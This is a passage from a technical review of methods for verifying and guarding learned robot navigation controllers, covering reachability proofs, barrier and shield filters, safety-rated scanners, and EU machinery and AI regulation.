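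The model also fixes which rays are reflected at each pose, whereas a real ray may be reflected on one run and not the next. The paper reports no physical runs with the denoiser, so it is unknown whether the denoiser makes the car crash less often. The paper describes all 12 original controllers as verified, but the 2019 results show complete proofs for only seven.

### Measured error bounds

Another approach is to measure how wrong the perception software can be and include that error in the proof. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a simulated F1/10 car. A network and a tracking filter turned each LiDAR scan into an estimate of how far the car was from its planned path and heading. A simple hand-written rule steered the car.

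Geng and colleagues use conformal prediction to derive the error bound from recorded runs. In the method's basic form, the developer records the largest error in each of 1,000 runs and sorts these errors. A new run under the same conditions then has at least a 95% chance of staying within the 951st smallest error. One bound for the whole track would be too loose, because most of the error occurred near the corner. The researchers therefore divide the track into regions, each with its own bound, while keeping the 95% guarantee for the whole run. This produced smaller reachable sets than bounds that varied only with time.

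A 95% guarantee still allows one run in 20 not to be covered by the proof. For a 99.99% guarantee, the basic method needs at least 9,999 recorded runs. The runs here were simulated, so the bounds don't cover reflections on a real car.

In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022), Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues record how close each sampled run comes to a wall and estimate a risk measure such as CVaR from those distances. They then use the difference between two systems' paths to bound how much the risk can rise from one system to the other. For example, if the real car never strays more than 10 cm from its simulated path, a simulated clearance of 40 cm means a real clearance of at least 30 cm. This method avoids the long computation of reachable sets, but someone has to drive the real car to measure how far its path differs from the simulation.

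### Working backwards from the crash

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability starts from the collisions and works backwards to find every state that can lead to one. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest collision, zero or negative if the robot is already touching something. At the end of the period, the value V of each state is just l(x). For each earlier step, the program computes

V(x) = the smaller of l(x) and the lowest V among the possible next states.

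Several next states are possible because the floor may be slippery or a sensor reading may be wrong, and the calculation uses the worst of them. If V(x) is positive, the robot stays clear of obstacles for the whole period. The states where V(x) is zero or less form the backward reachable tube.

This version is for a fixed controller. The program can also assume that the robot always picks the best possible command, in which case the tube contains only states from which no controller could prevent a crash. The robot in the opening example, 0.2 metres from a wall at 1 m/s, is in that smaller tube. If a state is in the first tube but not the second, a better controller could have avoided the collision.

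The program stores V on a grid of states, so this method has no boxes that grow from step to step, but the grid needs a lot of memory. With 100 grid points per variable, position and heading need a million points, and adding forward speed and turning rate brings the total to 10 billion. Values between grid points are also approximate, so a developer should leave a margin around V = 0.

The standard calculation for choosing the best command assumes that the robot knows its exact state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) extends the method to a fixed controller that works from an uncertain estimate. At each grid point, the verifier α,β-CROWN bounds the commands the network could give for any estimate within the allowed error. The backward calculation then uses the worst of those commands.

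Lin and colleagues' example is a simulated lunar rover that drives in the dark at 1 m/s. For every second without headlights, its position estimate can drift by another 10 cm in each direction and its heading estimate by about 1°. Bounding the network's commands took about 30 minutes on one graphics card, and the backward calculation took 20 seconds. They used the results to work out how long the rover could safely drive before it had to turn on its lights and correct the estimate.

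They also tested a conventional planner by simulating 10,000 random error sequences from each grid point. These simulations missed many states from which the backward calculation found a collision. In a separate comparison, NNV 2.0, a tool that propagates sets, produced an unsafe region 1.9 times as large as theirs for a period of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. The gap widened because NNV's overestimates accumulated.

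The result can depend heavily on the assumed error. Lin and colleagues tried to prove that a simulated aircraft steering by camera would stay on the runway as it taxied. The proof succeeded when the error bounds covered 99.68% of the errors on a set of test images, but it failed at 99.7%, and they had to retune the controller.

The rover's network imitated a planner and received a position estimate, not a LiDAR scan. In a known building with nothing moving, the same method should work for a TD3 controller with LiDAR, because the map and the robot's pose determine the ideal scan. The grid then has to cover only the pose and any speeds that affect the motion, however many rays the network uses. The verifier would still have to bound the network's response to errors in all those rays.

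### What the tools can do in 2026

Newer tools are much faster than the 2019 version of Verisig. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes DiffReach, a program that runs the whole calculation on a graphics card. It alternates between bounding the network's output and moving the set of possible states forward in time, and it keeps the linear relations between variables throughout. In one test, splitting the starting set into eight parts cut the volume of the reachable sets from 91.94 to 27.56. The running time rose only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds, because the card processes the parts together. For six linked drones with 72 state variables in all, 100 steps took 0.2 seconds.

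Verification is still difficult over long periods. For a single drone with a neural controller, the reachable sets were typically 1.9 times as large as the region that sampled runs covered. Over a period five times as long, this ratio rose to 18.6, excluding the 42% of cases in which the sets grew without limit. Splitting reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of unlimited cases to 24%.

Shen and Chou also report that systems that switch suddenly between kinds of behaviour remain a problem. LiDAR creates such switches whenever a ray moves from one wall to another. DiffReach's speed on drones therefore doesn't show that it could handle 1,081 rays in a corridor. Manganaris and colleagues report that methods of this type have succeeded mostly in small simulated tasks with accurate models.

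Training can make a controller easier to verify. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a method that trains controllers on sets of inputs instead of single inputs. On four tasks, including simple navigation, these controllers could be verified for disturbances up to nine times as large as with other training methods. But according to *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025), it is still hard to find a network that provably reaches its goal among many obstacles.

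Mapless navigation adds a more basic problem, because a sensor model requires the positions of the walls. The F1/10 proofs cover one shape of corridor and don't apply to a wider one or one with a cupboard in it. A developer could treat the corridor's width as another uncertain quantity, say from 1.4 to 1.6 metres, but each such quantity enlarges the set that has to be split.

Ivanov and colleagues suggest using the structure of the building to avoid long proofs. If every car that enters a corner within 10 cm of the centre also leaves it within 10 cm, at a speed and heading that the proof for the next corner allows, a single proof covers any number of identical corners. This requires tight sets. In the corridor example, each of the ten boxes was ±40 cm wide at the end, too wide to fit within the ±10 cm starting range, although the car's actual position would have been well within it.

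Moving people make verification harder still. Someone who can walk at 1.5 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 3 metres after two seconds, a region wide enough to block most corridors. A worst-case proof over 7 seconds would therefore fail for any controller that has to pass a person. The person could also block any of the rays, which multiplies the branches to check. Waite and colleagues leave other moving agents to future work.

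One way around this is to make assumptions about how people walk. Manganaris and colleagues describe a method that computes probable positions instead of all possible ones, which researchers have used to steer a real robot around people. With this method, the guarantee is only as reliable as the predictions. The other way is to predict over a shorter period. In half a second the same person can move only 75 cm, so a program on the robot can repeat a short check with each new scan.

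## Correcting unsafe commands while the robot runs

Repeating a short check with each new scan helps only if the robot can act on the result, so a safety filter also corrects unsafe commands. Ten times a second, the TD3 actor proposes a command and the filter tests it against a safety condition. If the command passes, the filter sends it to the motors. Otherwise, it sends the closest command that meets the condition. This does not change the actor's weights, so a developer can add a filter to a controller that has already failed verification.

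A filter works the same way whether TD3, PPO or a person with a joystick supplies the commands. The learned controllers in the experiments below were trained with PPO, SAC or imitation learning, not TD3. The results are most likely to apply to TD3 when the developer adds the filter after training. Whether they apply is less certain when the filter runs during training, because it changes what the critics learn.

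### A speed limit that shrinks with distance

Many recent filters use a control barrier function, a function h of the robot's state that is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. For a robot driving straight at a wall, let d be the distance to the wall and 0.4 metres the margin it must keep. Then h = d − 0.4. Driving at speed v shortens the distance at the same rate, so h′ = −v. The barrier condition is

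h′ ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the developer chooses. Here it becomes

v ≤ α(d − 0.4).

At 0.8 metres with α = 1, the limit is 0.4 m/s, so the filter lowers a command of 0.5 m/s to 0.4 m/s. At 0.5 metres the limit is 0.1 m/s. A robot driving exactly at the limit has h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero without reaching it.

A larger α lets the robot slow down later. With a top speed of 0.5 m/s, the filter starts to act 0.9 metres from the wall if α = 1, and 0.525 metres if α = 4. But the robot holds each command for a time step Δt, so αΔt must not exceed 1. At ten commands a second, α = 20 would allow a speed of 0.4 m/s when the robot is 2 cm from the margin. The robot would then move 4 cm before the next command, crossing the margin by 2 cm. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar bound for curved boundaries, with an error term that shrinks faster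 than the time step.

If the obstacle is at an angle β to the robot's heading, the speed limit is αh/cos β. With α = 1, a robot driving through the middle of a doorway 0.9 metres wide slows to about 0.23 m/s. It never gets through a doorway 0.8 metres wide, because the margins on the two sides meet in the middle.

### When no command meets the condition

If the obstacle also approaches the robot at speed u, then h′ = −v − u, and the limit becomes

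v ≤ αh − u.

For a person approaching at 0.5 m/s from 0.8 metres away, α = 1 gives 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 m/s. The robot would have to back away, which the controller of Cimurs and colleagues cannot do. Even standing still breaks the condition, so the condition is infeasible, meaning that no available command satisfies it.

Raising α only postpones the problem. With α = 2, the filter still allows the robot to drive at 0.3 m/s, but the speed limit falls below zero once the person is within 0.65 metres. A robot that can't get out of the way can't guarantee its distance from someone who keeps walking towards it, and can at best guarantee that it will be stationary when they touch. The filter also needs an estimate of u, which a single scan doesn't provide.

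Braking limits cause the same trouble with fixed obstacles. The equation h′ = −v treats speed as if the motors could change it instantly. To follow the limit v = αh, the robot has to brake at a rate of αv. At 0.5 m/s with α = 4, this rate is 2 m/s², which is just achievable for a robot that can brake at no more than 2 m/s². With α = 10, the filter allows the same robot to travel at the full 0.5 m/s until it is 5 cm from the margin, but stopping takes 0.5²/(2 × 2) = 6.25 cm.

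Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, derives the condition that a robot with limited braking must meet, v ≤ √(2ah) for a braking rate a. This is the Dynamic Window Approach's stopping test with a margin added. Kim calls any smooth function that is positive only in collision-free states a candidate barrier. A candidate becomes valid once someone shows that, in every state the claim covers, a command within the motors' limits meets the condition. The standard theorem guarantees safety only for valid barriers, so a paper that assumes its barrier is valid assumes the safety it is meant to prove. Kim gives the example of a robot that touches a wall while moving towards it at the speed of light, which would have to count as safe under that assumption.

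Many demonstrations also assume that the robot stops as soon as the software commands it to. Kim points out that such a robot can avoid fixed obstacles just by stopping, so its lack of collisions is weak evidence that the same method would prevent them on a robot with momentum.

To stay safe throughout a journey, a robot needs recursive feasibility, which means that every permitted command leaves at least one permitted command for the next step. An ordinary barrier filter checks only the current step. Chauhan and Garg (2026) note in *BarrierFormer* that a robot can meet the filter's condition at every step and still reach a state where no command satisfies it.

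When a step is infeasible, software usually relaxes the condition as little as possible. Park and colleagues had to do this in 0.4% of the calculations during training. At 50 calculations per simulated second, that is an average of once every five simulated seconds, though such cases probably came in clusters. Their filter only guided training. If it had corrected commands on a real robot, the guarantee would not have held at those steps.

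### Building a barrier from a LiDAR scan

A scan contains hundreds of points, and each has its own barrier. Sankaranarayanan, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments*, draw an ellipse around the robot's body and require every point to stay outside it. For a point at (x, y) relative to the robot and an ellipse with half-lengths a and b,

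hᵢ = (x/a)² + (y/b)² − 1.

An ellipse with half-lengths of 0.6 and 0.35 metres fits through a corridor one metre wide, whereas a circle with a radius of 0.6 metres doesn't. The filter then merges all the barriers into one:

H = −(γ/κ) ln Σ exp( −κ tanh(hᵢ/γ) ).

The constants γ and κ set how closely H follows the smallest hᵢ. If H is at least zero, so is every hᵢ, so the filter has to solve for only one condition however many points there are. But H falls as the number of nearby points grows. With γ = 1 and κ = 20, 100 points at the same distance give an H that is 0.23 lower than a single point would, so the filter keeps the robot farther from a flat wall than from a thin post.

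Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested the filter underground on a four-legged robot. They report that it worked reliably in narrow corridors, with moving obstacles, and after sudden errors in the robot's estimated position. Their model assumes that obstacles are fixed and that the robot can move in any direction. A differential-drive robot can't move sideways, so it needs a different version.

Steering is a particular problem for such a robot. In the wall example, the turning rate ω doesn't appear in h′ at all, so the filter can slow the robot but never turns it away. Park and colleagues use a barrier based on relative velocity:

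h = vₓ + λv_y² + μ,

where vₓ is the speed at which the robot and obstacle move apart (negative if they are closing in) and v_y is their relative sideways speed. The positive quantities λ and μ are larger when the obstacle is farther away. Suppose λ = 2 and μ = 0.3. Closing in at 0.5 m/s with no sideways motion gives −0.2, which is unsafe, but adding 0.4 m/s sideways gives 0.12. The robot can therefore restore safety by steering past the obstacle as well as by braking.

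Errors in the readings can reduce the margin. If every ray reads 0.1 metres too long, the robot in the wall example settles 0.3 metres from the wall instead of 0.4. With a delay of τ seconds, ατ has to stay below about 0.37 for the robot to approach the margin without crossing it, so a delay of 0.2 seconds limits α to about 1.8.

### Shields

A shield is a filter that checks each action and replaces any that would break a rule. The developer writes the rule, such as "at every step, no collision", in temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events, and a synthesis program builds the shield from it. With the shield, the robot never breaks the rule, provided the developer has described the robot's motion and surroundings correctly. However, the replacement action may not be a good move towards the goal.

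Running a shield at every step takes computing time. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) reduces this time by switching the shield on only where the network might be unsafe.

1. A sampling program splits the network's input range into boxes and labels each one probably safe or unsafe.
2. The verifier Marabou tries to prove the property in each box labelled safe, and relabels the box if it finds a counterexample.
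3. A clustering program merges the unsafe boxes, of which there were about 60,000 in one task, into fewer and larger ones.
4. While the robot runs, the shield checks the action only if the current observation falls inside an unsafe box.

The researchers trained more than 250 controllers with PPO for each of two tasks and kept the best five for each. In Particle World, a simple two-dimensional navigation task, none of the five collided in 100 random trials, but Marabou found unsafe inputs for all of them. In a separate measurement without the shield, collision rates were 0.21% to 0.62%, low enough that 100 trials could easily include no collisions. With the shield, which changed 5% to 11% of the actions, there were no collisions.

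| Task | Steps on which the guided shield ran | Computing time, shield always on | Computing time, guided shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 29–45% | 31–40 times | 13–22 times |
| Mapless navigation | 1–62% | 4.4–4.8 times | 1.5–3.6 times |

The times are given as multiples of the time without a shield. In mapless navigation, three controllers needed the shield on fewer than 4% of steps and the other two on more than half. Corsi and colleagues skipped the Marabou proofs in that task to save time, so whenever the shield was off, the only evidence that the network's command was safe was the sampling program's statistical estimate.

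The saving in computing time may not matter for a small TD3 actor. If the network takes 0.1 milliseconds, keeping the shield always on multiplies that by 4.8, to about half a millisecond. At ten commands a second, 100 milliseconds are available for each command. Leaving the shield on is then simpler, and its guarantee doesn't depend on sampled boxes.

### Backup manoeuvres and reachable sets

A predictive filter solves the problem of recursive feasibility by always keeping a tested way to stop.

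1. Simulate the proposed command for one time step.
2. From the resulting state, simulate a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking, until the robot is at rest.
3. If the whole path is clear, execute the command and store the manoeuvre.
4. Otherwise, execute the manoeuvre stored at the previous step.

As long as the obstacles are fixed and the simulation is accurate, the robot can always fall back on the stored manoeuvre. The filter must also treat unscanned space as occupied, or the robot could hit something behind a corner while braking. At 0.5 m/s with braking at 2 m/s², the robot travels 5 cm in one more step and 6.25 cm while stopping, so the filter intervenes about 11 cm before the margin. A barrier filter with α = 1 starts to slow the robot 50 cm before the margin.

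*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used a filter of this kind while training a simulated differential-drive robot with SAC. The backup was a second trained controller, and the filter accepted a command only if that controller could still bring the robot to a safe state such as a stop. In one task the robot drove to a goal past four pillars, and in the other it followed a circle inside a square wall. Neither task had any safety violations across five training runs. Another filter, which needed less computation, used a network to estimate whether each state was safe and allowed some violations, though fewer than training without a filter. Preventing every violation depends on accurate predictions, which are easier to make for a simulated robot than for a real one.

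Simulating a single path doesn't allow for wheel slip or sensor error. A filter can account for these by computing a reachable set for the next half-second or so and accepting the command only if the whole set stays clear of obstacles and leaves room to stop. DiffReach's calculation times of a few milliseconds suggest that this check is fast enough for simple models.

The other form of run-time reachability uses the Hamilton-Jacobi value V, which the developer computes in advance for the best possible avoiding commands. The filter passes a command if V stays positive and otherwise applies the avoiding command. It therefore intervenes only when the robot is about to enter a state from which avoiding a collision is no longer guaranteed. Computing V on a grid requires a map, and Oh and colleagues put the practical limit at about six state variables. In an unknown building, the visible obstacles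 change with every scan, and recomputing V each time is too slow.

### Filters around people

Allowing for everything a person could do makes a filter very cautious. Most filters therefore predict the person's motion and allow for some error.

Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, tested a safety filter with a wheeled robot, a camera and one walking person. They start from the relative-velocity barrier that Park and colleagues use and subtract a multiple of its uncertainty. The uncertainty is larger for the person's speed than for their direction, because people change speed more readily than direction. In simulation, the filter could use exact positions, but only for people who had appeared in one of three recent camera frames. Across three controllers and three scenes, the filter raised the share of runs without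 a collision from 53.0% to 91.5%. It reduced collisions with the person from 21.6% to 7.3% of runs, compared with 12.1% when it ignored the uncertainty.

Even with the margin for uncertainty, the robot hit the person in about one run in 14. A likely reason is that people changed speed or direction while outside the camera's view. Yoo and colleagues describe the margin as an allowance for uncertainty, not a probabilistic guarantee. They then trained a network to imitate the filter using only camera images and speed. On a real robot, collisions fell from 51 in 90 runs to 19 in 90.

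Conformal prediction, which Geng and colleagues used to bound perception errors, can also attach a probability to this margin. If recorded encounters give a 95% bound of 0.4 metres on the error in predicting a person's position one second ahead, the filter keeps the robot at least 0.4 metres, plus the widths of the person and the robot, from the predicted position. Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann proposed a conformal filter for reinforcement-learning controllers in 2023.

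The 95% applies to one prediction. Over 20 independent encounters, the chance that the person stays within the circle every time is about 36%. To cover ten future moments together at 95%, the simplest method requires 99.5% for each, which makes the circles larger. People also react to the robot, so prediction errors recorded around a slow, hesitant robot may be smaller than those around one that drives up quickly and makes people jump aside. The developer therefore has to record new data after changing the controller.

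The table sets out what each type of filter guarantees and what has to be true for the guarantee to hold.

| Filter | Guarantee | Motion | Sensing | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | The robot stays outside the margin | Some command within the motors' limits always meets the condition | Any errors fit within an added margin | Fixed, or moving at a known speed |
| Shield | The robot never breaks the written rules | The rules describe each action's effect correctly | The inputs to the rules are correct | They behave as the rules describe |
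| Predictive, with backup | The robot can always stop in clear space | The model is accurate and the brakes work | Unseen space counts as occupied | Fixed, or with a limited speed |
| Run-time reachability | No collision during the computed period | Model errors stay within a stated limit | Position errors stay within a stated limit | Their speed stays within a stated limit |
| Conformal | People stay inside the predicted regions with a stated probability | The robot can keep out of those regions | The robot detects and tracks each person | People behave as in the recorded data |

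None of these filters can protect against an obstacle that the sensors miss, such as a closed glass door.

### Training with the filter in place

A filter can also prevent crashes during training, but the controller may then come to rely on it. In the wall example, the filter reduces proposed speeds of 0.45 and 0.5 m/s to 0.4 m/s, so both lead to the same reward and next state. If the replay buffer stores the proposed commands, the critics learn the same value for both. The slope between them is then zero, so TD3's update does not train the actor to slow down by itself. If the buffer stores the corrected commands instead, it contains nothing above 0.4 m/s for that state. The critics then have to extrapolate the value of faster commands, and the actor may move towards an overestimate.

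Yang and colleagues measured this reliance in controllers trained with PPO. Their robot was a simulated disc that could move in any direction among round obstacles. One version of the training added a reward term that penalised commands that broke the barrier condition or differed from the filter's correction. The table gives success rates in 1,000 random test layouts.

| Used in training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
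|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

Once its filter was removed, the controller trained with a filter but no safety reward did worse than one that had never had a filter. Adding the safety reward prevented most of this loss. Training with both the filter and the reward gave 92.7%, but the reward alone gave 91.9%, and the difference could be chance. Under random disturbances the gap widened to 91.7% against 87.6%, so training with the filter may help there. The simulated vessel described earlier also improved greatly once training penalised each intervention.

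Executing the corrected commands can also slow training. The method of Park and colleagues, which executes the controller's own commands, reached 95% success after 114 million steps, while their adaptation of CBF-RL didn't reach it in 600 million. But a variant of CBF-RL that penalised only the most dangerous obstacle reached 95% after 277 million steps, so much of the delay came from adding up penalties over many obstacles. When the obstacles moved faster, at up to 0.8 m/s, only Park and colleagues' method reached 95%, while the variant ended at 88.5%. Executing the controller's own commands therefore seems to help in crowds. But the trained controller runs without a filter and has no safety guarantee. In the physical test among pedestrians, its barrier value fell below zero three times, although the robot didn't hit anyone.

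Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not lower the best achievable performance. Their theorem concerns a perfect filter, which replaces a command with a safe one only if the robot would otherwise leave the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. Every safe command remains available, so the best policy trained and run with this filter earns as much reward as the best policy that never leaves the safe set. In their experiments, controllers trained with approximate filters earned at least as much reward as unfiltered SAC.

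The theorem requires the robot to start in the safe set and the training algorithm to converge, but nobody can guarantee convergence for TD3 with neural networks. It also assumes that the filter knows the true state, whereas a LiDAR scan leaves out much of it. A barrier filter with α = 1 is far from perfect in this sense, because it slows the robot 50 cm before the margin when 11 cm would be enough. The comparison is only with other safe policies, so a policy that takes risks could earn more reward.

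### Filters that leave the robot stuck

A filter changes commands but doesn't plan a route. If a wall stands between the robot and its goal, the actor may keep commanding forward motion while the filter keeps lowering the speed. With α = 1, a robot that starts 0.4 metres from the margin is less than 3 mm from it after five seconds. By then the scan hardly changes, so an actor without memory keeps outputting the same command and the robot stays where it is.

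In one of Chauhan and Garg's comparisons, a planner that used barrier conditions to guide its paths kept a simulated drone from colliding in 99% of runs, but the drone never reached its goal.

A filter can prevent collisions without causing as many timeouts. In Yoo and colleagues' simulations, the filter raised the timeout rate from 4.1% to 14.7% and the success rate from 48.9% to 76.8%. Most of the runs in which it prevented a collision must therefore have reached the goal.

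A barrier that responds to steering and an outline that fits the robot's body both make deadlocks less likely. A developer can also log every intervention by the filter. If the filter has overridden the actor for several seconds and the robot has made no progress, the software can request a new waypoint or start a recovery behaviour. The recovery commands should pass through the filter too.

### Learned barriers

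Writing a valid barrier by hand is difficult when it must account for braking, body shape and moving obstacles, so some researchers train a network to compute h. *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* (2024) does this for a flying robot with LiDAR. In 1,000 simulated runs per setting, the robot received a constant command to accelerate towards pillars or walls, so every run would have ended in a crash without the filter. Adding noise to the LiDAR readings raised the success rate. The software keeps the shortest distance in each group of readings, so noise makes obstacles appear closer and the filter more cautious.

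A learned barrier can be invalid even when it tests well. Chauhan and Garg trained theirs on simulated LiDAR, labelling an observation safe if no collision followed within 32 steps. A state that leads to a crash at step 33 therefore counts as safe. The controller they trained with this barrier runs without a filter and avoided collisions in 94.8% to 100% of runs, depending on the robot model. Each figure comes from 96 runs, so even 100% is compatible with a true collision rate of about 3%.

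Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, limits how wrong the network can be. The learned value has the form

h = distance to the nearest obstacle − correction,

where the network supplies only the correction and cannot make it negative. Whatever errors the network makes, h is never positive inside an obstacle that the robot has detected. It can still be positive in a state from which the robot can no longer stop. Take the earlier example of a robot that is 0.2 metres from a wall and needs 0.25 metres to stop. If the network gives a correction of 0.15 metres, h is 0.05 and the state counts as safe. In simulation and on real ground and flying robots, Derajić's filters and planners still avoided collisions better than ones that used distance alone or hand-designed rules.

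A verifier can turn a learned barrier into a certificate by proving that some available command meets the condition in every state where h is at least zero. Verifiers have done this for networks with two to six inputs, but a barrier that takes a LiDAR scan has many more. The proof would also need a model of how the scan changes as the robot moves, which again requires the positions of the walls. Without this proof, the learned barrier remains a candidate in Kim's sense, and the developer has to measure the collision rate with the filter running.

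## Deciding whether the robot may be deployed

By this stage a developer may have thousands of test runs, a proof about the network's commands and a filter that corrects them. Each covers part of the risk and depends on assumptions that may not hold in a real building. An assessor therefore usually starts by assuming that the TD3 planner will one day give the worst possible command, and asks what would stop the robot then. On most industrial mobile robots, a separate system would stop it, whatever the planner commands.

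### A stop that doesn't depend on the planner

A safety-rated laser scanner monitors an area around the robot called the protective field. "Safety-rated" means that the scanner checks itself for faults and that its maker has shown how rarely a dangerous fault would go unnoticed. If anything enters the field, or if the scanner fails or loses power, the scanner's output switches off, and a safety controller cuts the drive power and applies the brakes. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires protective devices to stop the moving parts, or keep them still, if a component fails or is missing.

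The network's commands reach the motors by another route, and none of them can release the brakes. An assessor can check this on the circuit diagram, then test it with a program that always commands full speed.

The field has to be at least as long as the distance the robot needs to stop. At speed v, with reaction time t and braking rate a, that distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a).

At 1.2 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1 m/s², the robot needs 0.24 + 0.72 = 0.96 metres to stop, before any margin. The margin has to cover errors in the scanner's readings, worn brakes and slippery floors. If a heavy load reduces the braking rate to 0.8 m/s², the stopping distance rises to 1.14 metres. At 0.6 m/s with the original braking rate, it is 0.30 metres, which is why many robots switch to a shorter scanner field when they slow down.

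The planner has to work with these fields. A TD3 controller that learned to brake at the last moment would repeatedly trigger the stop. The developer can prevent this by adding the protective field to the training simulator and penalizing the controller whenever something enters it.

### What the stop misses

A safety-rated scanner has the same blind spots as the planner's LiDAR. It can miss a glass door, and it can miss hazards above or below its scanning plane, such as a table top, a forklift's raised forks or the edge of a loading dock.

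A 0.96-metre field is also long enough only if the person stands still. If someone walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s and enters the far end of the field, the two meet after about 0.35 seconds, while the robot is still moving at 1.05 m/s. The robot takes 1.4 seconds to stop, and the person walks 2.24 metres in that time, so the field would have to be 3.2 metres long for the robot to be stationary when they meet. A field that long would keep stopping the robot in a busy aisle. Someone can also walk into the robot's side, where the field is usually narrow.

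Stopping can itself cause harm if the load falls. A rigid stack begins to tip forward when the braking rate exceeds

g × b/h,

where g is 9.8 m/s², b is the horizontal distance from the stack's centre of gravity to its front edge, and h is the height of that centre above the platform. For a uniform stack 2 metres tall and 0.6 metres deep, the limit is about 2.9 m/s². Braking at 3 m/s² would halve the stopping distance from 0.96 to 0.48 metres, but it could throw the stack onto the person the robot stopped for.

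Nguyen and colleagues propose a way to plan for harm of this kind. They assume that a failure will happen and define its impact as

probability that the failure harms someone or something × severity of the harm.

The planner adds this to the cost of each movement. A robot carrying a bottle of hot water past a person would then hold it on the side away from them, and take more care with hot coffee than with iced water. The method doesn't estimate how often failures occur, so an assessor needs to get that figure elsewhere. Its list of faults is still useful for testing. It includes weakening motors, falling voltage and complete loss of power, any of which could occur while a warehouse robot is turning with a full load.

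### Standards for mobile robots

ISO 3691-4 (ISO, 2023) sets safety requirements for driverless industrial trucks and ways to verify them. Its examples of such trucks include automated guided vehicles and autonomous mobile robots, so it covers most warehouse robots, whatever planner they use. It has no requirements for towed trailers. ISO has marked the 2023 edition for revision and is drafting a successor.

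ISO 13482, first published in 2014, is a standard for personal care robots, including mobile robots that help people at home. ANSI/A3 R15.08 is the American series of standards for industrial mobile robots, with separate parts for the robot and for its installation at a site. A manufacturer has to choose the standard by the robot's use, since the same wheeled base could carry crates in a factory or medicine in a home.

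These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. For a network that does perform a safety function, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) describes risk factors and methods for using AI in that role.

### European law from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Some summaries give 14 January, but IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that the EU miscalculated the original dates and corrected them a few days later. Dealers may still sell robots that manufacturers placed on the market under the directive before 20 January 2027.

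An autonomous mobile machine must either work in an enclosed, guarded zone or carry devices that detect people, animals and other obstacles. Some machines will need both. Where relevant, a supervisor must also be able to monitor the machine remotely and stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to run while remote supervision is off.

Some of the general requirements apply to a learned planner even if it has no safety function. Errors in the logic of a control system must not lead to hazardous situations, and a TD3 network that chooses velocities is part of that logic. The manufacturer can presumably meet this requirement by showing that other measures prevent a bad command from hurting anyone, without proving that the network never gives one.

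The rules on outside assessment are narrower. A manufacturer needs a notified body, an independent organisation approved for this work, for products on one list, which includes machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensures a safety function. Person-detecting scanners and safety controllers are on a second list. Their makers can declare conformity themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements, according to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission. In April 2026 the Commission was still preparing its first decision listing such standards under the new regulation. A driverless truck is on neither list, so its manufacturer does not need a notified body just because it adds a learned planner with no safety function.

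The rules are less clear if the developer relies on the TD3 network itself to protect people. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", and the weights of a TD3 actor normally stay fixed after training. Intertek (2025) nevertheless argues that the term can include models that learned only before deployment. Intertek is a testing company and might gain work from that reading, but the wording allows it. The Commission's guide may settle the question, though IBF Solutions describes the chapters available so far as drafts that could still change. A developer planning to use a network this way should ask a notified body early.

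### The AI Act after its 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, stopped most of those duties from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that a manufacturer will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

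The new requirements will cover an AI system built into a machine only if it is a safety component and the machine needs outside assessment. The amendment excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or performance. But it counts any system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

Whether a planner falls under the exclusion therefore depends on the rest of the robot. If the protective stop catches every dangerous command, a planner failure delays the robot but endangers nobody. If the robot drives near a loading dock and only the planner keeps it from the edge, a failure could kill someone. The planner would then be a safety component under the AI Act, even if the manufacturer describes it as a convenience. It would probably still not be high-risk, because the robot does not need outside assessment, but there is no official guidance on this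 case yet.

| Rule | Date | Does it reach a learned planner with no safety function? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4 | June 2023 edition, under revision | Yes, as part of the truck |
| Machinery Regulation, general requirements | 20 January 2027 | Yes, as part of the control system |
| Machinery Regulation, compulsory notified body | 20 January 2027 | No |
| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 | Only if its failure would endanger people and the robot needs outside assessment |
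| AI Act's own duties for high-risk products | 2 August 2028 | No, most do not apply directly to machinery |

### Weighting proofs by how often each task occurs

None of these rules gives a failure rate for the planner. Dong and colleagues calculate one from proofs about separate groups of starting states, using a method with two levels. At the local level, they use closed-loop verification to check each small region of starting states. At the global level, they weight each result by how often the robot starts there:

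failure probability = sum over all regions of (probability of starting in the region) × (probability of failure from that region).

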